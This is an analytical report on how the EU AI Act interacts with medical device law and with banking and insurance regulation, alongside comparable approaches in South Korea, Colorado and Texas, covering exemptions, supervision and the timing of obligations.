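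The class does affect how closely the notified body examines a device. The notified body audits the company's quality system in every case. For class III, it also reviews each device's technical file, whereas for class IIb it may review one representative device from each group of similar products. The joint guidance confirms that this sampling also applies to the AI Act's requirements. If the company sells several similar programs, the notified body might therefore certify one without reviewing how the company trained it. Two programs in the same group can still fail in different ways because they learned from different images. This is a real weakness given the precedent of the PIP breast implants, which the notified body never tested.

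The company's main duties come from these sources:

| Duty | Device law | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the software works | Clinical evaluation, with a study in patients if necessary | Tests against accuracy measures and thresholds set in advance |
| Risk management | Risks to health and safety | Risks to fundamental rights |
| Data | Robust clinical data that represent the patients | Rules for the training data and a search for bias |
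| Records | A technical file and a unique device identifier | Automatic logs of how the software operates |
| Use by doctors | Safe design, instructions and any special training | Measures that let a person oversee the system |
| Cybersecurity | Protection against unauthorised access | Protection against attacks on the training data or model |
| Incidents | Reports of serious incidents | Reports of breaches of fundamental rights |

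The groups "strongly encouraged" manufacturers to use the AI Act's clauses on combined procedures. These clauses let a manufacturer add the new material to its existing quality system and technical file, and have the notified body check everything in one procedure.

### Data and human oversight

Device law mainly covers how well the finished software works in patients. The AI Act also covers the images used to train the software. Under the joint guidance, the company should make sure its data reflect the patients' age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition, and should identify groups for whom the software may work less well.

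This passage closely follows the wording of one of the ten principles that the American, Canadian and British regulators published in 2021. The two EU groups include it in their account of what device law requires, so a voluntary text from outside the EU seems to have shaped how European authorities interpret their own binding law.

The groups used their knowledge of the sector to qualify the AI Act's general rule on human oversight. The Act requires that, where appropriate, a person can interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar. That suits the X-ray software, since a radiologist can ignore a mark on the image. But stopping a surgical robot halfway through a cut could endanger the patient, so the groups advise that the software of a highly autonomous robot should not allow human intervention during critical parts of an operation. They expect the manufacturer to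 settle this in its risk assessment.

The X-ray company must also consider how radiologists will react to the marks. A tired doctor may stop looking closely at images the software has left unmarked. The groups tell manufacturers to advise on education and training that would help users, such as radiologists, interpret the output and avoid foreseeable misuse. They don't set a minimum number of hours or a standard course.

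### Planned changes and monitoring after sale

Hospitals will eventually buy new X-ray machines whose images look slightly different. The company could plan to retrain its software on these images and release the new version only if it still finds a fixed share of tumours in a test set. If the company describes this plan in its technical file and the notified body assesses it at the first certification, the update does not count as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act and needs no new assessment. The FDA proposed a similar approach in 2019.

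The Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes in general, but the groups discuss this exclusion only for systems that continue to learn after sale. They expect future EU guidance to build on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum.

Both laws require the company to monitor its software after sale. The AI Act also requires the company to examine, where relevant, how the software interacts with other AI systems. For instance, a hospital might use a second program to decide which X-rays a radiologist sees first, and an error in one program could make an error in the other harder to notice. Hospitals that use the software must also monitor how it operates and, where relevant, inform the manufacturer.

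### Questions that the guidance could not settle

The groups repeat that data must be "sufficiently representative" but do not explain how many images of women or of older patients would be enough. They were waiting for the Commission's general guidelines and for harmonised standards, and planned to write advice specific to medical devices once the Commission had finished its guidelines.

In other places the two laws differ, and guidance cannot change either of them. The groups conclude that a change planned under the AI Act should not count as a change to the certified device under device law. This is sensible, since a company gains little from planning an update if device law still requires a new approval. But device law has no such clause, and it requires the notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. A court could decide that the guidance goes beyond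 the law. The groups acknowledge that the AI Act has its own concept of a substantial modification, so a manufacturer has to check each unplanned change under both laws.

The laws also treat risk differently. Device law allows a manufacturer to accept some risk if the medical benefit outweighs it. The AI Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but provides no comparable method for weighing a risk to fundamental rights against a benefit. Suppose the X-ray software helps radiologists find more tumours in both men and women, but helps men more. A doctor might want to use it immediately because everyone benefits, while a discrimination lawyer might ask why the company did not collect more images of women first. The joint guidance includes fundamental rights among the risks to manage, but does not explain how to resolve such a case.

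Part of the document is already out of date. Its answer on devices already on the market gives 2 August 2027 as the start of the high-risk duties, but the 2026 revision postponed them by a year. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a vendor's explanation of the guidance, still gave the old date in August 2026. A manufacturer relying on that date would prepare too early, which is better than too late, but the error shows how quickly guidance can become outdated when legislators amend the law it explains.

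### Does the AI Act duplicate device law?

While legislators were negotiating the AI Act, MedTech Europe (2022), the industry's European association, asked for it to be better aligned with device law. Its later article *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives two examples from its members. A company that makes pathology software for detecting cancer must already prove that the software is clinically valid, manage its safety throughout its life and monitor it after sale. The association argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without adding "a single meaningful patient safety check". It makes the same argument about glucose monitors that use AI, on the grounds that the risk to the patient cannot be separated from the device.

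These examples show that the laws cover similar subjects, but they include no figures for cost or delay. They also make the burden look larger than it is, since the AI Act does not send a medical device through a separate procedure. Manufacturers must still add material to their files and apply two tests to each change, and notified bodies need a further designation and staff who understand AI.

The industry has a better argument in the need for qualified staff. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report on the reform of device law, records that shortages emerged and manufacturers withdrew critical devices after the 2017 regulations began to apply. The EU extended the transition periods several times. If notified bodies must also judge training data, certification could slow further, and patients can suffer when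 a useful device arrives late. The size of this effect is unknown because the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

The first argument for keeping the AI duties is the gap that the device authorities themselves described. OpenRegulatory lists seven existing processes that manufacturers must extend to meet the AI Act, from risk management to monitoring after sale. It sells templates for this work, but its list matches the joint guidance.

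Research on chest X-rays shows why the additions could matter. In 2021 Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that models trained on large public collections of these images wrongly labelled ill patients as healthy more often if the patients were women, Black, or covered by the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. A product with this flaw could still have good average results. A careful notified body might find the flaw under device law alone, since clinical data must represent the intended patients. The AI Act makes the flaw harder to overlook because it explicitly requires manufacturers to check their data for bias.

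TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, takes this side of the argument. Its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns against quietly removing medical devices from the AI Act during the device reform. The association's members earn money from testing and certification, so they have an interest in strict requirements, as manufacturers do in lighter ones.

### The proposal to make device law the main framework

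On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed COM(2025) 1023, a reform of both device regulations. Its general purpose is to reduce the burden on manufacturers, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025). One provision would move the device regulations from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Most of the Act would then no longer apply directly to the X-ray company, putting it in a similar position to a carmaker.

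Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* called the move "a disruptive shift" that would exempt devices from most of the Act's requirements. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD expected the requirements to move into an annex of device law. Both could be right at different times, because the Act's duties would stop applying directly when the change took effect, but device law would gain its own AI rules only when the Commission used its new powers to write them. In between, the X-ray company would still need good clinical data, but no explicit rule would require it to examine its training images for bias.

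The Commission estimated the reform's savings but did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the key features of existing law would stay the same. That reasoning may hold for device law, but it is less convincing for the AI provision, which would replace duties that apply directly with duties the Commission has yet to write.

Legislators debated the same move during the 2026 revision of the AI Act. On 26 March the European Parliament voted for it by a large majority, Medical Device Network reported. Gilbert, an observer quoted in the same article, welcomed the plan but expected a "disorderly transition" before its benefits arrived. The member states wanted to keep both sets of requirements and prevailed, according to MedTech Europe. Devices stayed in Section A, and the new Article 2(13) gave the Commission a limited power to remove duplicated requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing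 expected the device reform to become the main way to resolve the overlap.

Governments were more open to the move there. In June 2026, a month after the deal on the AI Act, the Council of the EU reported that several governments supported a single framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. Some wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to write AI rules for devices. Several delegations worried about the combined effect of the reform's simplifications, which include a smaller role for notified bodies with lower-risk devices. That change could take some medical AI out of the high-risk category even if devices stayed in Section A.

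If the move to Section B becomes law, manufacturers will no longer need much of the joint guidance, because only one of the two sets of duties will apply to them directly. The passages on data, oversight and planned changes could stay useful for longer, because the Commission could draw on them when it writes AI rules for devices.

The reform was still under negotiation in December 2026. Parliament's health committee had approved amendments that largely keep the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 8 December the member states' health ministers adopted their own negotiating position, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). The testing association TÜV-Verband criticised that position the same day, in *Medizinprodukte*, for lower AI safety requirements and fewer independent checks. This suggests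 that the ministers kept at least part of the AI provision. The association proposed instead lighter and cheaper checks for manufacturers with a proven record of quality.

Parliament and the ministers must still agree on a common text. Until that text takes effect, devices remain in Section A, and the X-ray company has to prepare for August 2028 without knowing whether the AI Act's duties will apply to it then.

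## Banks and insurers under the AI Act, 2018 to 2026

The original AI Act lets banks and insurers meet some of its requirements by complying with certain rules for their own sector. Device makers are still lobbying for the same concession. The drafters could offer it to financial firms because those firms already had to maintain internal controls, and their supervisors had been writing guidance on statistical models for years.

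### Guidance on models before the AI Act

In April 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued a letter on model risk known as SR 11-7. It warned that a model can be wrong and that a bank can use a sound model for the wrong purpose. Banks were to have each model tested by people who had not built it but had the knowledge and standing to get it changed. The letter called this "effective challenge". Banks were also to compare a model's predictions with what later happened. If a mortgage model expected 2% of borrowers to default and 5% did, the bank had to find out why.

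The US agencies stated in 2018 that supervisory guidance like SR 11-7 does not have the force of law. Large banks had nonetheless built model validation teams around it because examiners used it in inspections.

SR 11-7 was mainly about harm to the bank. In November 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore paid more attention to customers in its 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) for firms that use AI and data analytics. Under these principles, a firm should not systematically disadvantage a group of people unless it can justify the decision, and customers should be able to ask which data affected a decision about them. Firms could decide how much checking each use needed. The principles were soft law, and they led to a second piece of soft law in November 2025, when the authority proposed more detailed guidelines on managing AI risk.

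Under the EBA's 2020 loan guidelines, a bank should document its credit model, look for bias in it, and let staff override its results. Under the EBA's separate guidelines on internal governance, business units manage the risks they take, risk and compliance staff check those units, and internal auditors review both. Banks call these groups the three lines of defence. The AI Act made this structure more important.

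### Which duties a bank can meet through banking rules

A provider of a high-risk AI system needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and documenting the AI system and for assigning responsibility. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17* makes an exception for financial institutions already subject to internal governance rules under EU financial law. They meet most of this duty by complying with those rules, but they must still have procedures for managing the AI system's risks, monitoring it after launch and reporting serious incidents.

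Article 26 contains a similar exception for institutions that use a high-risk system. They must monitor how the system operates, but they meet this duty by complying with the financial rules on internal governance. Other clauses let them store the technical file and the system's automatic logs with the records that financial law already requires. They don't need a second archive, but all the record-keeping requirements still apply.

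Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 158*, a law firm's copy of the drafters' explanation, describes such exceptions as limited and extends them to insurers.

The AI Act recognises binding financial rules, but not guidelines, as equivalent to some of its own requirements. But Directive 2013/36 is very general on governance, and the EBA's guidelines spell out what it involves. If a supervisor used the guidelines to conclude that a bank's governance was inadequate, the bank could be in breach of the directive and no longer able to rely on the exception in the AI Act. Guidelines written for banking in general can therefore affect whether a bank complies with the Act, although the Act does not mention them.

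The exception also brings in soft law from outside banking, because Article 17(4) requires institutions using the exception to take the AI Act's harmonised standards into account. One of the standards the Commission requested covers quality management. The Act does not specify what a bank should do if that standard goes further than its supervisor's expectations.

### Who supervises a bank's AI

Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the national authority that supervises a financial institution also enforces the Act for high-risk systems directly connected with the institution's financial services. A member state can choose another authority if it ensures coordination. When the European Union gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over some AI systems in 2026, it excluded systems covered by this rule that financial institutions provide. A bank that builds a credit model on top of its own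 general-purpose AI model would therefore still answer to a national authority.

The arrangement is more complicated for the euro area's largest banks, because the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises them directly. The ECB checks whether these banks are financially sound, but it cannot enforce the AI Act. A large bank's mortgage program will therefore have two supervisors with different aims, even where the national authority enforcing the Act also supervises banks.

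### The EBA's comparison of the two sets of rules

In 2025 the EBA compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law. It focused on credit scoring and assessments of creditworthiness, the uses in its sector that the Act classifies as high-risk. In November it sent the results to the European Commission in a letter and published a factsheet.

According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, the EBA matched the AI Act's duties for banks that use high-risk systems to duties in existing EU financial law. Monitoring the system corresponds to the duty in Directive 2013/36 to identify, manage, monitor and report risks. Keeping logs corresponds to record-keeping duties in the regulation on bank capital and the directive on payment services. Reporting incidents corresponds to the duty to report major IT incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on the IT security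 of financial firms.

The EBA found no significant contradictions between the two sets of rules and called them complementary. It saw no immediate need to write new guidelines or review existing ones. *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, adds that sector rules replace the Act's duties only where the Act makes an exception. Most duties have no exception, so banks must build them into their existing procedures, and financial regulation alone will not always be enough.

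For 2026 and 2027, the EBA planned to promote a common approach among financial supervisors and the authorities that enforce the AI Act. It would also advise the AI Office and take part in an AI Board subgroup on financial services.

The EBA compared legal texts, which can show whether a bank is able to obey both the AI Act and banking law, but not whether two supervisors will read them the same way or how much work complying with both will take. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* similarly argues that the absence of contradictions does not mean that the frameworks fit together smoothly, or that a bank that satisfies its prudential supervisor automatically complies with the Act.

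The EBA's decision not to write guidelines is also open to question. Four days after it published its factsheet, the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission and supervisors for clearer guidance instead of new rules. Bird & Bird sees the two positions as aligned, since neither institution wanted more regulation. But a bank could learn how to add the Act's data requirements to its loan procedures from the guidance Parliament requested, not from the EBA's factsheet. The EBA may have had a good reason to wait, because the Commission still had to write its own guidelines on high-risk systems. Advice from the EBA could have been out of date within months, as part of the joint guidance on medical devices was.

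### The mortgage program, duty by duty

Suppose that the bank from the start built its mortgage program itself. It is then both provider and deployer, and most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on it:

| AI Act duty | Nearest banking rule or guidance | Relief for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Internal governance rules | Mostly met through those rules |
| Risk management | Control of credit, legal and IT risks | None, but the bank can combine the processes |
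| Training data and bias | EBA loan guidelines | None |
| Technical file and logs | Records of models and loans | Kept with the banking records |
| Human oversight | EBA loan guidelines on overriding a model | None |
| Accuracy and cybersecurity | Model testing, and DORA for IT security | None |
| Monitoring during use | Internal governance rules | As deployer, met through those rules; as provider, none |
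| Reporting serious incidents | DORA reports on major IT incidents | Perhaps limited to breaches of fundamental rights, if DORA's reporting counts as equivalent |
| Fundamental rights assessment | Data protection impact assessment | None, but the bank can reuse relevant parts |
| Conformity assessment and registration | Nothing comparable | None |

The relief covers organisation and paperwork, where banks were already strong, but not the requirements that are new to them, chiefly those on data. A bank's records show whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it turned down would have. If its loan officers once refused too many applicants from one district, the program has few repaid loans from that district to learn from and may repeat the pattern. The EBA only advises banks to look for bias, but Article 10 of the Act requires it. Banks must also consider whether their data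 represent the people who will apply.

The Act requires few private companies to carry out a fundamental rights assessment, but those that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do so. Before first using the system, they must set out which groups it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain. Unlike a bank's usual risk analysis, which estimates the bank's losses from bad loans, this assessment covers harm to applicants, such as those wrongly refused a loan.

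A bank that buys the program is only a deployer, so the supplier needs the quality management system. If the supplier is an ordinary software company, it cannot use the exception for financial institutions and must meet Article 17 in full. The same program can therefore be subject to more AI-specific procedures when a bank buys it than when the bank builds it. This is defensible, since no banking supervisor inspects the software company, but it disadvantages small banks if suppliers pass on the cost.

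According to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 classify a system that scores people's credit as high-risk, even when a bank makes scoring only one function of a larger program.

A bank may avoid the duties through timing. Under the 2026 revision, they apply to a system already in use before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank that launches its program in November 2027 could run it for years without meeting the requirements in the table, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. That gives banks a reason to rush new models into service and then delay improving them, which is the opposite of what SR 11-7 and the EBA's guidelines recommend.

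### What the ECB and Ireland asked for

The most detailed criticism came from the European Central Bank, a banking supervisor, while legislators were revising the Act. Its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) welcomed the exceptions for banks, which spare them double reporting, but identified several problems in how supervision under the Act fits with banking supervision.

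One problem is secrecy. National authorities that enforce the AI Act are supposed to pass useful information to the ECB, but the ECB has no clear legal basis for sending any back. The ECB explained in its drafting proposals that these authorities would then have to repeat investigations it had already carried out. The gap matters more because of the exceptions, under which whether a large bank meets the Act's duty on quality management depends on whether it follows the banking rules on governance. The ECB is best placed to know whether the bank follows those rules, but it may be unable to tell the authority that has to decide.

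Another problem concerns the internal models banks use to calculate how much capital they need. The Act's recitals exclude these models from the high-risk category. However, EU capital law requires a bank's internal ratings to play an essential role in approving loans, which ties them closely to the credit scoring models that the Act classifies as high-risk. The ECB warned that the two supervisors could give the bank conflicting guidance, probably at different times. For example, applicants' postcodes might make the mortgage program better at predicting defaults, which a prudential supervisor would value, but an authority enforcing the AI Act might want them removed because they reveal too much about ethnic origin.

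The EBA's finding and the ECB's warning are compatible. The EBA looked for rules that contradict each other, whereas the ECB expected trouble from rules that are each reasonable but can push a bank toward different actions. The ECB conceded that even a full exchange of information would not remove the cause of that trouble.

The ECB also wanted legislators to exclude simple statistical methods, such as logistic regression, from the high-risk category when banks use them on their own for credit scoring. Logistic regression gives each fact about an applicant a fixed weight and turns the total into a probability of default, so anyone with the formula can see how much each fact counted. The ECB argued that such models lack the "black-box" character that the Act's stricter duties are meant to address, and that supervisors already examine them closely. Banks had raised a similar objection to the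 Commission's 2021 draft, which listed statistical methods in its definition of AI.

The argument for the exclusion addresses concerns about explanation better than concerns about discrimination. A transparent formula can still give heavy weight to a fact that disadvantages one ethnic group, and an applicant can lose a mortgage as a result. Such a flaw is easier to find in a short formula than in a complex model, but someone still has to check for it, and the Act makes that check compulsory. Because these methods are common in banking, the exclusion could also have removed a large share of credit scoring from the Act's main requirements.

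Legislators adopted none of the ECB's three drafting proposals. They did not change the article on information sharing or the entry on credit scoring in the high-risk list. They also kept a rule requiring national AI authorities to consult the sector's own authorities, as appropriate, before issuing guidance on AI in a field covered by other EU law. The rule should prevent some contradictory advice, but it does not allow the ECB to share files.

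In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of member states' remarks, Ireland asked for the Act to define "financial institution", perhaps by listing the relevant laws as Annex I does for products. The term determines who can use the exceptions and which authority is in charge. A bank clearly qualifies, but a company that lends money without taking deposits is a harder case because EU rules on its internal governance are much less extensive than those for banks. The revised Act still has no definition. Ireland also wanted consultation if a deadline of August 2027 proved unworkable for banks. The duties for credit scoring now start in December 2027, which gives banks more time.

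### How well prepared the banks are

No authority can enforce those duties yet, so there are no decisions or fines to examine. The best available evidence comes from workshops on credit scoring and fraud detection that the ECB held with 13 banks in 2025. About half of the banks had introduced a policy or committee specifically for AI. They were also listing their AI systems and assessing their own compliance with the Act. According to Linklaters, the ECB thought more work was needed to make sure risk managers and internal auditors oversaw AI properly, and found only a few banks that had effectively adapted their data standards to AI models.

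The ECB looked at only thirteen banks and was not testing compliance with the AI Act, but its findings are relevant to the Act's exceptions for banks. Those exceptions let banks' internal governance replace some of the Act's duties, and the ECB found that governance of AI was still incomplete. It also found weaknesses in data management, where the Act gives banks no relief.

### Insurance: guidance for what the Act leaves out

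The Act classifies only one use specific to insurance as high-risk: assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. But insurers use AI for pricing, claims, fraud detection and sales in every line of business, according to the *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA). They mostly develop these systems themselves. In 2024, EIOPA reported that half of the non-life insurers it surveyed used AI, compared with about a quarter of life insurers. Much of the industry's AI, such as programs that price car insurance, is therefore outside the Act's main requirements.

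EIOPA took a different approach from the EBA. In August 2025 it issued its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management*, which explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI. According to a note by the AAE (2025), the association of Europe's actuaries, the opinion covers AI systems that the Act neither prohibits nor classifies as high-risk. The binding laws it interprets are Solvency II, which requires insurers to have effective governance and risk management, the Insurance Distribution Directive, which requires them to treat customers fairly, and DORA.

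Under the opinion, an insurer first assesses how much harm an AI system could do, based on factors such as the number of customers affected and how independently the system acts, and then chooses measures in proportion. A program that prices car insurance for a million drivers needs much stronger measures than a chatbot that gives out opening hours. The measures cover fairness, data, records, explanations, human oversight, accuracy and security, and are similar to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

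That resemblance raises the question of whether EIOPA filled a gap or extended the Act through guidance. Legislators decided which insurance uses were high-risk and left out car and home insurance. A critic could say that EIOPA has reintroduced a lighter version of the same duties for systems that elected legislators chose to leave out. DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) disagrees, saying that the opinion interprets existing law and introduces no new rules. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox likewise noted, when the opinion was still a draft, that insurance law already applied to the uses left out.

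The second view is more convincing for most of the opinion. The AI Act did not repeal an insurer's duty to control its risks, and a car insurer whose program charges one ethnic group more can face lawsuits and penalties under equality law. The Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning in the French banking case, when it treated the risks of badly designed products as a matter of governance. The opinion's advice on explanations has a weaker basis. Insurance law entitles customers to clear information about the policy they are buying, but gives them no general right to learn how a model calculated the price. So when EIOPA expects insurers to explain a model's results to customers, it comes closer to creating a new duty than to interpreting an existing one.

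Because the text is an opinion, it has limited power to do harm if EIOPA went too far, or good if it did not. National supervisors must declare whether they will follow EIOPA's guidelines, but they do not have to do so for an opinion. A car insurer active in several countries therefore has no official list of which supervisors follow it.

In its March 2026 reply to Parliament's resolution, the European Commission (2026) pointed out that it must review the Act's list of high-risk uses every year and can add financial ones if new evidence supports this. If it added car insurance pricing, the Act's binding duties would replace EIOPA's opinion for programs that do this.

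## South Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom, 2023 to 2026

Few countries have linked sector rules to a general AI law as elaborately as the EU. South Korea passed a general act and planned to let firms in some regulated sectors meet some of its requirements by complying with their sector's own laws. Colorado took a similar approach but rewrote its law before it applied. Britain has no general AI act and relies on its existing regulators.

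### South Korea: sector law counts towards the general act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its counterpart to the EU's high-risk systems is "high-impact" AI. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), this means systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in a listed area. The ten areas include drinking water, medical devices, nuclear safety, transport, school assessment, and decisions such as hiring and lending. The government can add others by decree.

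The Korean definition is based on the field of use and the possible harm, so it avoids the odd results that the EU's product route produces for sterile instruments. But it uses the vague word "significantly", which companies must first interpret when they assess their own systems. They can then ask the science and ICT minister for a ruling.

A company offering high-impact AI has to manage risks, explain results where technically feasible, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records. Many hospital suppliers and banks already do some of this under other laws. In September 2025 the science ministry published a draft decree to deal with the overlap, after consulting the authorities for those sectors. Asia Business Daily reported that a medical company would need no duplicate verification if it met the safety and reliability standards of the law on digital medical products, and nor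 would a financial company that met the standards of the Electronic Financial Transactions Act.

This is recognition as equivalent, with the government naming in advance the sector laws that count. Companies get more certainty than if each had to argue its own case. The risk is that a sector law covers the same company but a different harm. The Electronic Financial Transactions Act, for example, is mainly about secure and reliable electronic payments, so a lender could comply with it without anyone checking whether its loan model treats women fairly. To address this, the draft counted only the *same* obligations, which leaves much of the judgment to the officials who compare them.

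Non-binding guidance supplies much of the detail missing from the Act. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the text gives "scant detail" on what the duties involve or who in the supply chain owes them. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a government agency published practical guidelines, including one on high-impact AI, on the day the Act took effect. Companies therefore had only drafts to prepare from until the duties began.

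The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so there are no penalties by which to judge the Act. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The closest thing to a result comes from a lawyer, Lee (2026), in *AI 기본법 시행 이후 헬스케어 기업의 전략적 변곡점*. A month after the Act took effect, Lee wrote that health companies faced somewhat less uncertainty because officials were interpreting "high-impact" flexibly. That helps the companies, but it may leave out uses of AI that matter to patients.

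Some critics consider the Act too weak and others too burdensome, though it could be both. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argued that the draft decree prioritised industrial promotion so heavily that the regulatory part became "largely symbolic". Kim and Omaar (2025), writing for the American think tank ITIF, argued that labels and high-impact designations create paperwork without making companies more accountable.

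Legislators have already amended the Act, but the amendments do not address this dispute. The article list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) shows new articles on research institutes and on help with the cost of AI products, but none in the chapter on trustworthiness. The decree changes planned for July 2026 concern matters such as public purchasing and people with poor access to AI, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

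### Colorado: a law that changed before it applied

Colorado's 2024 act required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. It also included clauses for sectors that already had a regulator, with much more generous terms for insurers than for banks (Colorado General Assembly, 2024).

An insurer subject to a 2021 state law on insurers' use of algorithms and outside consumer data was automatically "in full compliance", so nobody had to compare the two laws. Hall & Evans' *2024 End of Session Report* (2024), written by industry lobbyists who took credit for the exemption, says the original bill would have put insurers under the attorney general for data that the insurance division already regulated.

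A bank was in full compliance with the act if a state or federal supervisor examined it under "published guidance or regulations" on high-risk AI that were at least substantially equivalent to the act. At a minimum, the guidance or regulations had to require the bank to audit its AI regularly for unlawful discrimination and reduce any that it found or could foresee.

Colorado's clause is unusual because it would have accepted a supervisor's non-binding guidance as equivalent if the guidance was strict enough, whereas the EU accepts only binding law. Existing guidance might not have been strict enough, since SR 11-7, the 2011 letter on model risk, was mainly about harm to the bank. The act named no authority to certify guidance in advance, so a bank would have had to judge for itself whether the guidance qualified, carry the burden of proof and, if the attorney general disagreed, defend its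 judgment in court.

None of this ever took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that legislators postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026. The AI company x.AI challenged the act, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless x.AI's lawsuit delays it.

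The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It concentrates on telling people when software has materially influenced an important decision about them. It also redraws the line between the layers:

| | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | In full compliance if subject to the 2021 insurance law | The same for insurance business, but not for hiring |
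| Banks | In full compliance if examined under equivalent guidance or rules | No general exception |
| Medical devices | Exempt if a federal agency had approved or cleared them, among other routes | Exempt from most of the law if under the oversight of the US Food and Drug Administration |
| Health care providers and insurers under federal privacy law | Exempt for certain AI recommendations that are not high-risk | Mostly exempt, except for hiring and some notices to patients |
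| Voluntary risk frameworks | Part of a defence | No role |

Colorado's rewritten AI law drops the conditional exemption for banks but keeps a broad exemption for medical devices. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* described the conditional exemptions for some federally regulated entities as gone, without this distinction.

If a Denver bank's program turns down a mortgage applicant in February 2027, the Colorado law requires the bank to have given notice that it uses such a program. Within 30 days, the bank must explain the decision and the program's part in it. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the bank must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". Federal credit law already requires lenders to send a notice after a refusal. The bank may use that letter for both purposes only if it also satisfies the Colorado law, so combining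 them saves little more than a second mailing.

The attorney general must write rules on these notices by the day the law takes effect, and may include guidance for particular sectors. The general authority thus adapts its own law to each sector, after consulting that sector's regulators. The legislature budgeted only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post.

### Texas: a voluntary framework as a legal defence

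The Texas law has applied since 1 January 2026 and requires less. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse outcome for one group does not by itself prove intent. A hiring program that unintentionally rejects too many older applicants would therefore not break this rule, though it could still break other laws.

The Texas ban on discrimination has separate clauses for banks and insurers. A federally insured bank counts as complying with the ban if it complies with all federal and state banking laws and regulations. Insurers are exempt when they provide insurance, provided that insurance law on unfair discrimination or similar practices applies to them. Neither clause requires proof that the sector's rules are as strict as the ban, because the legislature itself decided to treat them as equivalent for all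 the banks and insurers covered.

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards institute, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, organised around four tasks: govern, map, measure and manage. It added a profile for generative AI in 2024. Texas adopted this profile into law by naming it in the statute.

A company escapes liability under the defence if it both discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of the NIST profile or another recognised risk framework. Popular accounts sometimes make this sound like immunity for anyone who follows NIST, but a company that follows it faithfully and learns of the violation from the attorney general doesn't qualify on this route. Colorado's 2024 act was stricter because the company also had to cure the violation and, if it relied on NIST,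 comply with the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 as well.

Texas also gives a company a defence if it finds a violation through testing, through feedback, or by "following guidelines set by applicable state agencies". The last route could matter to sector regulators, because if the state's medical or banking authority published advice on checking AI, a company that found a violation by following it would be covered.

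Unlike Europe's harmonised standards, the NIST framework does not correspond to particular legal requirements. NIST wrote it for all kinds of organisations, set no thresholds in it and does not certify compliance. The attorney general can argue what "substantially complies" means, but a court decides. The profile is also an odd standard for a credit model that generates no content, although the company could choose another framework.

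By pointing to the "most recent version", the legislature avoided the problem that kept the police data recommendation from being updated after Schengen. But a federal agency can now change the terms of a defence under Texas law. This is a realistic possibility, because the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects, from its framework.

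Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties run from $10,000 for a curable violation to $200,000 for an incurable one, with more for each day a violation continues. Many cases should be settled within the 60 days, before anyone needs the defence, so it may be years before a court explains how far following NIST guidance protects a company.

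### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government could override both state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding.

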